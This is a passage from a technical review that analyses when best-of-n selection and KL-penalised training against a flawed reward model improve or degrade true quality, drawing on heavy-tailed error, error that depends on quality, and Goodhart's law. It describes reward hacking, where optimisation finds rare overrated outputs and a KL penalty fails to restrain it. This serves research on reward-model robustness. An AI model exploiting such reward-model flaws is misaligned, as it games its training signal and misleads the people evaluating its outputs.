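For some heavy tails lighter than any power law, the gain over random selection falls even more slowly as n grows. If the tail of the error shrinks like e^(−√x), the gain is proportional to 1/ln n by the same reasoning, so going from 1,000 candidates to a million only halves it.

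Best-of-n can keep improving as n grows even when scores are heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues derive the rate of improvement when correct answers have the heavier power-law tail. If the scores of correct answers have tail index 2 and the scores of wrong answers have tail index 3, the chance of picking a wrong answer shrinks like 1/√n. The limit theorem that predicts a return to random selection does not apply here, because the error depends on quality.

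### Better than random, but getting worse

Best-of-n can stay better than random selection even when increasing n no longer improves the result. The table shows values from the quantile identity for the right-or-wrong example, comparing Student-t error with normal error of the same standard deviation, 1.73.

| Candidates | Winner correct, Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) | Winner correct, normal error |
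|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 66% |
| 11 | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 66% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 93% |

With few candidates, heavy-tailed error does less harm than normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Rare, very large errors account for much of its standard deviation, so its ordinary errors are smaller. By 100 candidates the order has reversed, and the result with heavy-tailed error is 16 percentage points worse. The user still does far better than with random selection, but worse than if they had stopped at 11 candidates.

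The best n in this example is 11. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n at noise scales of 1 and 3, and find that it is 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3 degrees of freedom, and 22 to 24 with 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the noise scale barely changes the best n, but it lowers the quality at that n.

The shape of the Student-t density explains this. With scale σ and ν degrees of freedom, the logarithm of the density falls more and more steeply until the error reaches σ√ν, then less steeply beyond it. Scores are most informative near that point. More noise moves the point to a larger error but doesn't change the share of errors beyond it, which is 25% for 1 degree of freedom, 9.1% for 3 and 3.8% for 5. The top score of n candidates tends to lie near the level that one output in n exceeds, so the best n should be close to one divided by that share. This gives 4, 11 and 26, close to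 the exact values.

The rule assumes that quality varies little compared with σ√ν. When errors are small relative to differences in quality, reducing them further does increase the best n.

### Simulations up to 512 candidates

Gui and colleagues' simulations show both the early peaks and the slow return. For each combination of error distribution and correlation, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and compared the best n on a grid with n = 512. They counted a downturn only if a 95% interval for the drop, adjusted for choosing the best n from the same data, was entirely above zero.

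When quality was uniformly distributed, the downturns occurred with Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, and the heaviest tail gave the largest drops. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, quality peaked at 12 candidates and had fallen by 0.495 standard deviations at 512. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the peak to 32 candidates and reduced the drop to 0.296. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at 128 candidates and fell by only 0.018.

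Even in the noisiest of these settings, the winner still beat random selection. Its value, calculated from the quantile identity, is a little over a third of a standard deviation above the mean with 512 candidates, 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5.

Errors with 10 and 30 degrees of freedom produced no clear downturn in quality, although both have power-law tails and must eventually bring quality back to μ. At n = 512, the factor n^(−1/ν) is still about 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5. Under the rule for the best n, quality should peak near 200 candidates for 10 degrees of freedom and at a few hundred thousand for 30. A simulation that stops at 512 cannot distinguish error with 30 degrees of freedom from normal error, and the difference does not matter in practice to a user who also stops there.

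The distribution of quality matters too. Of 48 settings with additive error, 24 turned down when quality was uniform, 28 when answers were either right or wrong, and 17 when quality was normally distributed. Normally distributed quality has no upper limit, so an extreme score more often reflects extreme quality.

### When a flaw at the top becomes visible

A more general form of the argument does not depend on how the errors arise. Suppose that two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction d of scores. Best-of-n gives different expected quality under the two only if the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability

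1 − (1 − d)^n, which is at most n · d.

Multiplying the probability of selecting a flawed output by the range of possible quality gives the largest change in expected quality that the flaw can cause. If the top 1 in 10,000 outputs by score are all worthless, a user who draws 64 candidates will receive one of them about 0.6% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, this rises to 63%. A flaw in the top fraction d of outputs therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/d.

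The same calculation helps locate the part of the calibration curve responsible for a measured downturn. In the formula for the gain from one more candidate, a change in the curve at quantile u has the most weight when n is about u/(1 − u). A fall that begins at the 99th percentile therefore mostly affects results near n = 99, and one that begins at the 75th percentile mostly affects results near n = 3.

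This visibility rule protects small searches, but it also limits what small tests can show. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve and any largest tested n, another curve gives almost the same results up to that n but returns to its own mean as n grows further. A steady rise in quality up to 64 candidates is therefore good evidence about using 64 but poor evidence about using 10,000.

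### How far best-of-n can move from the original model

Best-of-n can return only what the language model has generated, so it is more restricted than many forms of training. At score quantile u, selection multiplies an output's probability density by n · u^(n−1), which is never more than n. If a fraction q of the model's outputs have some serious fault, best-of-n returns one of them with probability at most n · q, even if the reward model scores them very highly. For a one-in-a-million fault and 100 candidates, that is at most 1 in 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws.

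Researchers usually express the distance from the original model as a KL divergence. This is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-n, that logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, and the winner's average ln u is −1/n. So for continuous scores,

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Chi-squared divergence instead averages the squared probability ratio over the original outputs and subtracts 1. This makes it much more sensitive to a few outputs that become enormously more likely. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it is

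chi-squared divergence = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

At n = 100, the KL divergence is 3.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 49.

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that it is an upper bound in general, and exact when scores are continuous and each output has its own score. For example, if a model produces only two different replies, each half the time, best-of-n can at most return the better reply every time, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimators that use the selected reply's probability under the original model, because the formula can overstate the true divergence.

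The bound gives a fixed ceiling only for a fixed n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cautions that ln n still grows, though slowly, so the protection weakens as the number of candidates increases.

### The contrast with KL-penalised training

Developers can also use a reward model for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce higher-scoring outputs. They often subtract a penalty for KL divergence to keep the new model close to the old one. But a small KL divergence is a poor safeguard when the score is heavy-tailed. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

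The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, and lowers all other probabilities slightly to compensate. The average score rises by at least about c. The KL divergence from the original distribution is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability increased. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

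Suppose scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a training process raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from about one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises from 0 to about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Best-of-two has a larger KL divergence, 0.19, but its average score cannot exceed 1. If the process instead raises the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000, the average is still about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

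Best-of-n cannot reproduce this. Raising an event's probability by a factor of about nine million, as in the first case, would take at least that many candidates. Chi-squared divergence also shows the difference, rising from about 90,000 in the first case to 90 million in the second while the KL divergence shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to models that generate text one token at a time. They don't claim that training will find such a distribution. They think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let the score and the divergence grow together, which could still improve quality. They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because making rare, overrated outputs more extreme can then raise the average score while adding less divergence than improving ordinary ones would. The theorem therefore shows what is possible under a KL limit, unlike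 the best-of-n formulas, which describe how the procedure behaves.

### Limits on the score do not protect quality

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses this contrast to defend best-of-n formally. It replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large probability ratios more heavily. In one of its examples, a procedure picks the highest of n heavy-tailed values with probability c/ln n, and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the KL-based information that its choice carries about the values stays bounded but the average value it selects grows without limit, so a bound on that information is too weak to limit the average.

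For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is at most

ln[n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)] / (α − 1),

which grows like ln n. The bound on the average top score described earlier follows from this, given the paper's limit on how heavy the score's tail can be.

That limit excludes Student-t and Pareto scores, for which quality returns to μ fastest. Where the bound does hold, it rules out a runaway score of the kind that Theorem 1 allows, but it constrains only the score, so quality can still return to μ.

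At a fixed n, the average top score in best-of-n is bounded without any such tail assumption, as long as the scores have finite variance. Selection can shift the average of any quantity by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the selected and original distributions. For best-of-n, the average top score is therefore at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean score, which is 0.58 standard deviations for 2 candidates and 7.0 for 100.

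Lighter tails allow tighter upper limits. Mroueh proves that if scores have tails like those of a normal distribution, the average score can rise by at most √(2 · KL divergence) standard deviations. Strictly, the unit is a tail parameter, which equals the standard deviation when scores are normal. At n = 100 the limit is 2.69, close to the actual rise of 2.51 for normal scores. Mroueh also extends such limits from the learned score to true quality, subtracting a term for overestimation. But because these are upper limits, they do not guarantee that quality improves at all.

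### A guarantee based on correlation

A lower bound on true quality requires an assumption about how quality relates to the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation r between the two under the original model's behaviour. It says reward hacking occurs when optimising a score with positive r makes true quality lower than the original model's. The paper proves that the score minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true quality, and that a higher r allows a smaller penalty.

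Their experiments apply reinforcement learning to language-model training and to simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation. In all four, optimising the score without a penalty brought true quality below its original level. Penalising chi-squared divergence between the situations that the new and original systems encountered often gave better results than penalising KL divergence, and the results depended less on the exact size of the penalty.

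The same reasoning gives a guarantee for best-of-n, whose chi-squared divergence is known in advance. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their means. The score then equals r times the quality plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with quality. Selection can raise the average remainder by at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1). If T(n) is the average top score, the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above μ, is therefore at least

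[T(n) − √(1 − r²) · (n − 1)/√(2n − 1)] / r.

For normally distributed scores, best-of-n is certain to beat random selection when r exceeds the following values.

| Candidates | Correlation that guarantees a gain over random selection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The guarantee does not require error to be independent of quality, so it covers cases that the rate formula does not. The correlation it requires between quality and score is low enough to be useful for a handful of candidates, but high for a hundred. These thresholds cannot be lowered without a further assumption. For each one, quality can be defined so that it has exactly that correlation with the score, yet the winner is no better on average than a random output. With 100 candidates, for example, quality defined this way rises with the score up to about the 96th percentile and falls across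 nearly all of the outputs above it. With 1,000 candidates, the winner can be worse on average than a random output even when the correlation is 0.98.

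## The case that dependence between error and quality matters more than tail weight

The correlation guarantee holds whatever the relation between error and quality, but most of the other arguments so far, for and against best-of-n, assume that good and bad outputs are equally likely to receive an error of any given size. Real reward models probably make larger errors on some kinds of output than on others. If so, selection can fail even when the overall error distribution has light tails, or work even when it has heavy ones, depending on which outputs receive the largest errors.

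### A counterexample with normal error

By Theorem 6, best-of-n selects ever-better outputs as n grows if error is independent of quality and has a very light tail. Kwa and colleagues show that without independence, it is not enough for errors to average zero and have a light tail at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. The reward model therefore scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly and is noisy only for ordinary ones.

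If quality is standard normal and error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 6 is more than 300,000 times as likely to come from an ordinary output with an error between 5 and 7 as from an output of quality 6. Errors that large are far more common than outputs of that quality.

Expected quality tends to 1 because, among the ordinary outputs, the error has the same spread at every quality, so an extreme score still favours the best of them. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 0, the mean. Expected quality approaches 1 very slowly. By the quantile identity, the winner's expected quality is about 0.6 with 6 candidates, 0.34 with 100 and 0.4 with 1,000. If every output had the noisy error, it would be 1.1 with 100 candidates and 1.45 with 1,000.

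A small change to the example makes selection harmful. If the noisy outputs are instead those with quality between −2 and −1, the winner's expected quality tends to −1 as n grows, which is worse than 84% of all outputs. This happens even though every error is still either zero or normal and averages zero at each quality level.

A comment beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the original example and concludes that the success of selection under light-tailed error is fragile. When error is independent of quality, selection works partly because the reward model overrates good outputs as often as bad ones. If the model scores good outputs more accurately, they lose the benefit of being overrated, and the selected output can be worse.

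Kwa and colleagues also use dependence to explain an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, which should have prevented such a fall if error were independent of quality. They think quality probably fell because outputs with high error tend to have features that are bad by the true standard. They inferred this by elimination and did not measure the dependence. They also acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

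### When the spread of the error varies with quality

Gui and colleagues prove a general result about normal error whose spread varies with quality. Write σ(v) for the standard deviation of the error at quality v. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of a score s at that quality is

−(s − v)² / (2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

Expanding the square separates the effects of spread and quality:

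−s² / (2σ(v)²) + s · v / σ(v)² − v² / (2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

If σ is the same at every quality, so is the first term, and the comparison between good and bad outputs depends on the second term, which favours high quality more strongly as s grows. If σ varies with quality, the first term does too. It grows like s², so it eventually outweighs the second term, which grows only like s. The first term is least negative where σ is largest, so an extreme score points to the quality level with the noisiest scores, whether that level is good or bad.

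The theorem assumes that quality is bounded, that the error's spread σ(v) varies continuously with quality, and that a single quality level has the largest spread. As n grows, the winner's expected quality tends to that level. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually returns them. The overall error distribution is still light-tailed, because the spread at every other quality level is smaller than at the noisiest one.

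Gui and colleagues tested the result in 12 simulated settings. Quality was uniform from about −1.73 to 1.73, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error's spread rose steadily with quality in half of the settings and fell steadily in the other half, and it was about 7.4 times as large at one end of the quality range as at the other. Each half covered six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, with up to 512 candidates.

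When the best outputs had the noisiest scores, quality was highest at 512 candidates at all six correlations. When the worst outputs had the noisiest scores, it peaked earlier at four of them, at 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The drop from the peak to 512 candidates ranged from 1.94 standard deviations at 0.5 to 0.60 at 0.8. Quality cannot exceed 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so at 0.5 the winner must have ended at least 0.2 below the mean, worse than random selection. In the simulations where error was independent of quality, the heaviest tail, Student-t with 2.5 degrees of freedom, produced a drop of only 0.495 at a correlation of 0.5.

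At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no downturn appeared within 512 candidates. But high overall accuracy does not rule out a downturn. At a correlation of 0.8, the score's rank accuracy (how well it orders outputs by quality) was still 0.828.

Error whose spread increases as quality moves away from zero need not cause harm. Suppose a reward model multiplies quality by a random factor, so that S = V · (1 + Z) with Z normal. The spread of the error is then proportional to |V|. If quality runs from −3 to 2, the worst outputs have the largest spread, and the winner's quality tends to −3 as the number of candidates grows. If quality runs from −2 to 2, the best and worst outputs have equal spread, but selection favours the best because their mean score is higher. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the winner's quality kept rising up to 512 candidates, both when quality was uniformly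 distributed and when it was normally distributed.

### The same errors, with opposite results

The right-or-wrong example shows how much depends on which answers get the larger errors. As before, an answer is equally likely to be correct (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0). The table gives the odds for an answer that scores 10 in three cases: the error's scale is the same for correct and wrong answers, twice as large for wrong ones, or twice as large for correct ones.

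| Scale of the error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Laplace error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all answers | 1.5 to 1 correct | 2.7 to 1 correct | 13,000 to 1 correct |
| 2 for wrong, 1 for correct | 4.5 to 1 wrong | 27 to 1 wrong | 7 × 10¹¹ to 1 wrong |
| 1 for wrong, 2 for correct | 9.8 to 1 correct | 120 to 1 correct | 10¹⁷ to 1 correct |

Within each column, the last two rows have the same distribution of quality and the same overall distribution of errors. In both rows, half of the answers have errors of scale 1 and half have errors of scale 2. Yet a high-scoring answer is probably wrong in one row and probably correct in the other. No measurement of the errors alone, including their tail weight, could tell the two cases apart.

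In the table, the usual ranking of tails also reverses when wrong answers have the larger errors. Lighter tails make a high score better evidence of quality if the error scales are equal, but here they make it stronger evidence that the answer is wrong. Under normal or Laplace error, the odds against the answer grow without limit as the score rises. Under Student-t error, they level off at 8 to 1, so about 11% of the highest scorers are correct. If the correct answers have the larger errors instead, that share is about 89%.

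A short calculation extends the Student-t case to any bounded quality. Suppose that the error has a power-law tail with index α at every quality level, but that large errors are more common at some levels than at others, so P(X > x | V = v) ≈ c(v) · x^(−α) for large x. An extreme score then comes from quality v in proportion to how common that quality is, multiplied by c(v). As n grows, the winner's expected quality tends to

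E[V · c(V)] / E[c(V)] = μ + Cov(V, c(V)) / E[c(V)].

If error and quality are independent, c is constant, so the covariance is zero and the limit is μ, as in Theorem 5. The limit is above μ if large errors are more common among good outputs and below μ if they are more common among bad ones. For the limit to be exactly μ, quality and the rate of large errors need only have zero covariance, which is a weaker condition than independence but still a special case.

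When answers are either right or wrong, Gui and colleagues compare the score densities of the two groups. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct equal the original odds, μ to 1 − μ, times the ratio of the right group's density to the wrong group's at that score. This holds whatever form the error takes. They conclude that an extreme score is more likely to come from the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it is more likely to come from the group with the larger spread, and if the spreads also match, from the group with the higher average.

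The ratio of the two densities also has a practical advantage over tail weight. Applying the same increasing function to every score can change tail weight, but it doesn't change the ratio or which response wins.

### Scores without a tail

Dependence between error and quality matters even when scores have no tail. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a reward model that scores each answer 1 or 0, with best-of-n picking at random among the top-scoring candidates. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that score 1, and the false-negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers that score 0. The model can overrate only wrong answers and underrate only correct ones, so error and quality cannot be independent unless the model is perfect.

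The share of all answers that score 1 is q = (1 − μ) · a + μ · (1 − b). With probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, at least one candidate scores 1, and the winner is then correct with probability

μ · (1 − b) / q.

This is the model's precision, the proportion of its positive judgements that are right. As n grows, the winner's overall chance of being correct approaches this precision.

Suppose that 20% of answers are correct and that both error rates are 10%. As the number of candidates grows, the probability of selecting a correct answer approaches 69%. Halving the false-negative rate raises this limit to only 70%, while halving the false-positive rate raises it to 82%. With many candidates, missing a few correct answers matters little because other correct answers will score 1, but wrong answers that score 1 can still be selected however many candidates there are.

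If this reward model is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, the winner's chance of being correct rises with n toward the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and never turns down. If the model is more likely to accept a wrong answer, best-of-n does worse than random selection whenever n is 2 or more.

### Correct and wrong answers compete for the top score

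Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-n for right-or-wrong tasks by dividing the n candidates into two groups: about μ · n are correct and the rest are wrong. Best-of-n returns a correct answer exactly when the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Its success as n increases therefore depends on which group's maximum score grows faster.

As in the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, each maximum has a centre and a spread that depend on n. The tail-competition theorem divides the gap between the two centres by the larger spread. If this ratio grows without limit, the winner's chance of being correct tends to 1 when the correct answers' maximum has the higher centre, and to 0 when the wrong answers' maximum does. If the ratio converges to a finite value, the two limiting distributions determine the chance, which is the critical phase described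 earlier. The theorem relies on extreme-value approximations, which can be inaccurate at moderate n.

When the scores in each group are normal, a group's typical maximum is about its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The second term grows without limit as n increases, so for large enough n the group with the larger standard deviation typically has the higher maximum, whatever the means. The means determine which group has the higher typical maximum only if the standard deviations are equal. This agrees with Gui and colleagues' result for normal error with varying spread.

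Small samples depend on a different comparison. Let P be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two candidates, the score matters only if one is correct and the other wrong, so the gain over random selection is

μ · (1 − μ) · (2P − 1).

A second candidate therefore helps if P is above one half and hurts if it is below. Yano and colleagues combine this initial effect with the limit as n grows to get four patterns.

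| Second candidate | Group that wins at large n | Typical effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Correct answers | Steady improvement |
| Hurts | Correct answers | A fall, then a recovery |
| Helps | Wrong answers | A rise, then a fall |
| Hurts | Wrong answers | Steady decline |

If scores are normally distributed and the two standard deviations differ, these are the only possible patterns. The log-odds that an answer is correct are then a quadratic function of its score, so the calibration curve has at most one turning point, and so does the curve of quality against n. Quality rises and then falls as n grows when correct answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. Yano and colleagues often find this combination in the scores of real reward models.

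Setting the two approximate centres equal gives the value of n at which the wrong answers' top score catches up:

n* = exp((difference of means)² / (2 · (difference of standard deviations)²)).

For example, suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, with quality 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Each answer's score is its quality plus a normal error with mean zero, and the error's standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 69% probability of being correct, which is close to the highest probability at any score. Above a score of about 3.5, an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, and at a score of 6 the probability that it is correct is under 2%.

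The formula gives n* ≈ 7. Calculated from the quantile identity, the winner's chance of being correct peaks at about 65% with 5 candidates. It falls to 50%, the same as random selection, at about 64 candidates, and to 21% at 1,000. So n* is close to the best n in this example but far below the 64 or so at which the two groups have equal chances, mainly because √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum of a small normal sample. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover scale, not the exact optimum, and use it in a rule for when to stop sampling.

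Normal errors with an uneven spread did more damage here than the independent, heavy-tailed Student-t errors in the earlier example, even though the Student-t errors were larger, with a standard deviation of 1.73 compared with 1.27. Both examples had a success rate of 50%, but with 1,000 candidates the winner was correct 21% of the time here and 58% of the time in the earlier example.

But small differences in spread may never matter in practice. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000, and at 1.1 it would be about 5 × 10²¹. The argument from practical sample sizes therefore applies to dependence as much as to heavy tails, though the example shows that this argument can fail with a moderate difference in spread and only 64 candidates.

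### Dependence that does not change the outcome

Not every kind of dependence has this effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and ask when the verdict changes. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, it does not: expected quality still rises with the score. The reason is that, under joint normality, each extra unit of score changes expected quality by

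(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(S).

This slope is negative only if the covariance is below −Var(V), which is impossible when the error varies less than quality. It can happen when the error varies more. For example, if quality has variance 1, error has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.6, the covariance is −1.2 and the slope is about −0.08. The reward model then tends to give better outputs slightly lower scores, and picking the higher-scoring of two candidates gives a worse result on average than taking a single one.

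This is consistent with the results on varying spread. Joint normality allows the average error to change with quality, but it requires the spread of errors to be the same regardless of quality. It therefore excludes the dependence in both counterexamples, where errors average zero at every quality level and only their spread changes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi reach a different conclusion for heavy-tailed error. In their example, quality is exponentially distributed and the heavy-tailed error depends on it. Strong selection drives expected quality down to its minimum instead of returning it to the mean, and quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The order of the tails is the same in the right-or-wrong table when wrong answers have the larger errors.

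### What the independence assumption is for

Several readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to its assumption that error is independent of quality when the post appeared. One reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions. For example, smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling models of people. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains extremely skilful manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

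According to the reply in the same discussion, Thomas and Kwa assumed independence to isolate one cause of failure. Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law distinguishes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise, from extremal Goodhart, in which the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. Thomas and Kwa wanted to study regressional Goodhart because others had already formalised conflicts between a measure and a goal, and they thought it more interesting that selection can fail even when error and quality are independent. Even so, extremal Goodhart is probably the more important problem overall, according to the same reply.

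This is a sound defence of Theorem 5. The theorem shows that noise alone can erase the benefit of selection, even if the reward model has no tendency to favour bad outputs. Independence may also be a fair approximation when the features that make an output overrated, such as a confident tone, have little to do with whether it is good. Under a power law, the heavy-tailed result holds with a weaker assumption than independence, namely zero covariance between quality and the rate of large errors.

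The defence is weaker for the advice that Thomas and Kwa drew from the theorems. They recommended that anyone selecting on a flawed score have either reason to believe that its errors are light-tailed or an argument that dependence, or the way the system learns, helps. Another commenter replied that only the second condition matters, because independence is unrealistic. The examples with normal error support this objection. Lighter-tailed errors improve an evaluator if they are equally large for good and bad outputs, but if they are larger for bad ones, the lighter tail can make the highest-scoring outputs worse.

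## Which extreme-value results apply to sampled text and which do not

Extreme-value theory applies only in part to best-of-n, because the draws are pieces of text and the scores have no natural unit. Some results hold exactly, some hold only approximately, and some rest on assumptions that best-of-n does not meet.

### The scale of the scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them does not change the winner, but it can change their tail class. Let u be an output's score quantile for its prompt. If the developer replaces each score with u, the top score has a Weibull-type limit. Using −ln(1 − u) instead gives exponential scores and a Gumbel limit, and using (1 − u)^(−1/3) gives Pareto scores with index 3 and a Fréchet limit. All three versions select the same output, so the limit type of the top score gives no information about the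 winner's quality.

Theorem 5 also depends on the scale of the scores, because rescaling them can make the error depend on quality. Measuring tail weight on one scale therefore does not test whether the error is independent and heavy-tailed on another.

This limits a diagnostic from Gui and colleagues, who recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s and checking the slope at high s. A slope that keeps steepening indicates normal-like error, a constant slope indicates Laplace-like error, and a slope that flattens toward zero indicates a heavy tail. But a developer could produce any of the three plots from one reward model by rescaling its scores. The plot identifies the type of error only if the error is independent of quality on the scale plotted.

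Comparisons between the scores of correct and wrong answers are safer, because the conclusion of the tail-competition theorem does not depend on the scale of the scores, although the constants in its formulas do.

The meaning of "heavy tail" can also depend on how scores are scaled. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, model the gap below the maximum as P(1 − S ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ), and call the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 4, about 32% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 1/4 only one in 100 million does. A heavy tail in their sense means that many outputs score just below the maximum, whereas a power law produces a few outputs that score far above the rest. They recommend more cautious selection when κ is large, but this is not evidence for or against Theorem 5.

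### Squashed rewards in training

The scale of the scores does matter in KL-penalised training, because this training responds to the average score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart under such a penalty. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a change in the model can move the average score by at most √(KL divergence / 2), so a tiny divergence can produce only a tiny gain. In the earlier Student-t example, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% lifted the average score from 0 to about 15. If an S-shaped function first maps the scores to between 0 and 1, with 0 mapped to 0.5, the same change lifts the average from 0.5 to about 0.505.

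The developer has to squash each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn that squashing the average does not work, because a few extreme outputs can still push it close to its ceiling with almost no increase in KL divergence. They also point out that squashing can do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, if a stock-trading system were trained on clipped profits, its reward would not reflect the full size of very large gains or losses.

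Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* by training a language model with 2 billion parameters. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the result through an S-shaped function. They compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using another language model as judge and adjusting for length. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, while the one trained with the preferred method won 70.8%. A model trained on scores rescaled by the lowest and highest seen so far won 67.0%.

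Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean resulted in a win rate of 0%. One plausible reason is that the ceiling rises with the running mean as training raises the scores. Fixed ceilings reduced the damage in the same experiments.

None of this helps best-of-n, which would return the same outputs with or without the S-shaped function.

### Clipping and ties

Hard clipping is different because it is not strictly increasing. If a developer replaces every score above a cap with the cap, all the outputs above it tie. Best-of-n then chooses among them at random, which is how *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and Gui and colleagues both break ties.

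Suppose a fraction d of outputs reach the cap. With many candidates, at least one almost certainly does, so the winner is a random draw from the top fraction d. As n grows, the winner's expected quality tends to the average of the calibration curve Q over that fraction, instead of the value of Q at the very top. Clipping therefore helps if Q decreases toward the top of the clipped region and hurts if it increases.

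Both cases occur in the right-or-wrong example, where half of all answers are correct and the error has scale 1. Under Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom and no cap, the winner's chance of being correct returns to 50% as n grows. With a cap at a score of 2, which 13% of answers reach, it tends to 74%, slightly higher than any n achieves without a cap. A cap at 10 is too high to help much, since only one answer in 800 reaches it and 58% of those are correct. Under normal error, a cap at 2 lowers the limit from 100% to 87%.

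Ties can also arise by accident, because computers round the values of a strictly increasing S-shaped function. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard logistic function rounds to exactly 1 for any score above about 17. Yano and colleagues report that one widely used reward model gave correct answers to competition mathematics problems an average score of 18, so many of its best-scoring answers would tie after the logistic transformation.

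### Errors that do not change between draws

Jacobson and colleagues, like most of the literature, define a reward model as a fixed function of the prompt and the response. If the language model produces the same response twice, the response gets the same score and the same error both times. The error is random only because the response is sampled, whereas in statistical models of noisy measurement, each measurement usually has a new random error.

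This changes the limit for a single prompt. A language model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the exact result for that case when all the outputs have different scores. The probability that best-of-n returns an output is

(share of the model's outputs that score no higher)^n − (share that score strictly lower)^n.

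For the top-scoring output, the first share is 1 and the second is below 1, so the probability that best-of-n returns it tends to 1 as n grows. The expected quality of best-of-n therefore tends to the quality of that output. If answers are either right or wrong, the success rate on each prompt tends to 0 or 1.

Strictly speaking, neither Theorem 5 nor the three extreme-value limits can hold for one prompt. The set of possible scores is finite, so the errors are bounded and their maximum settles at a single value as n grows. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

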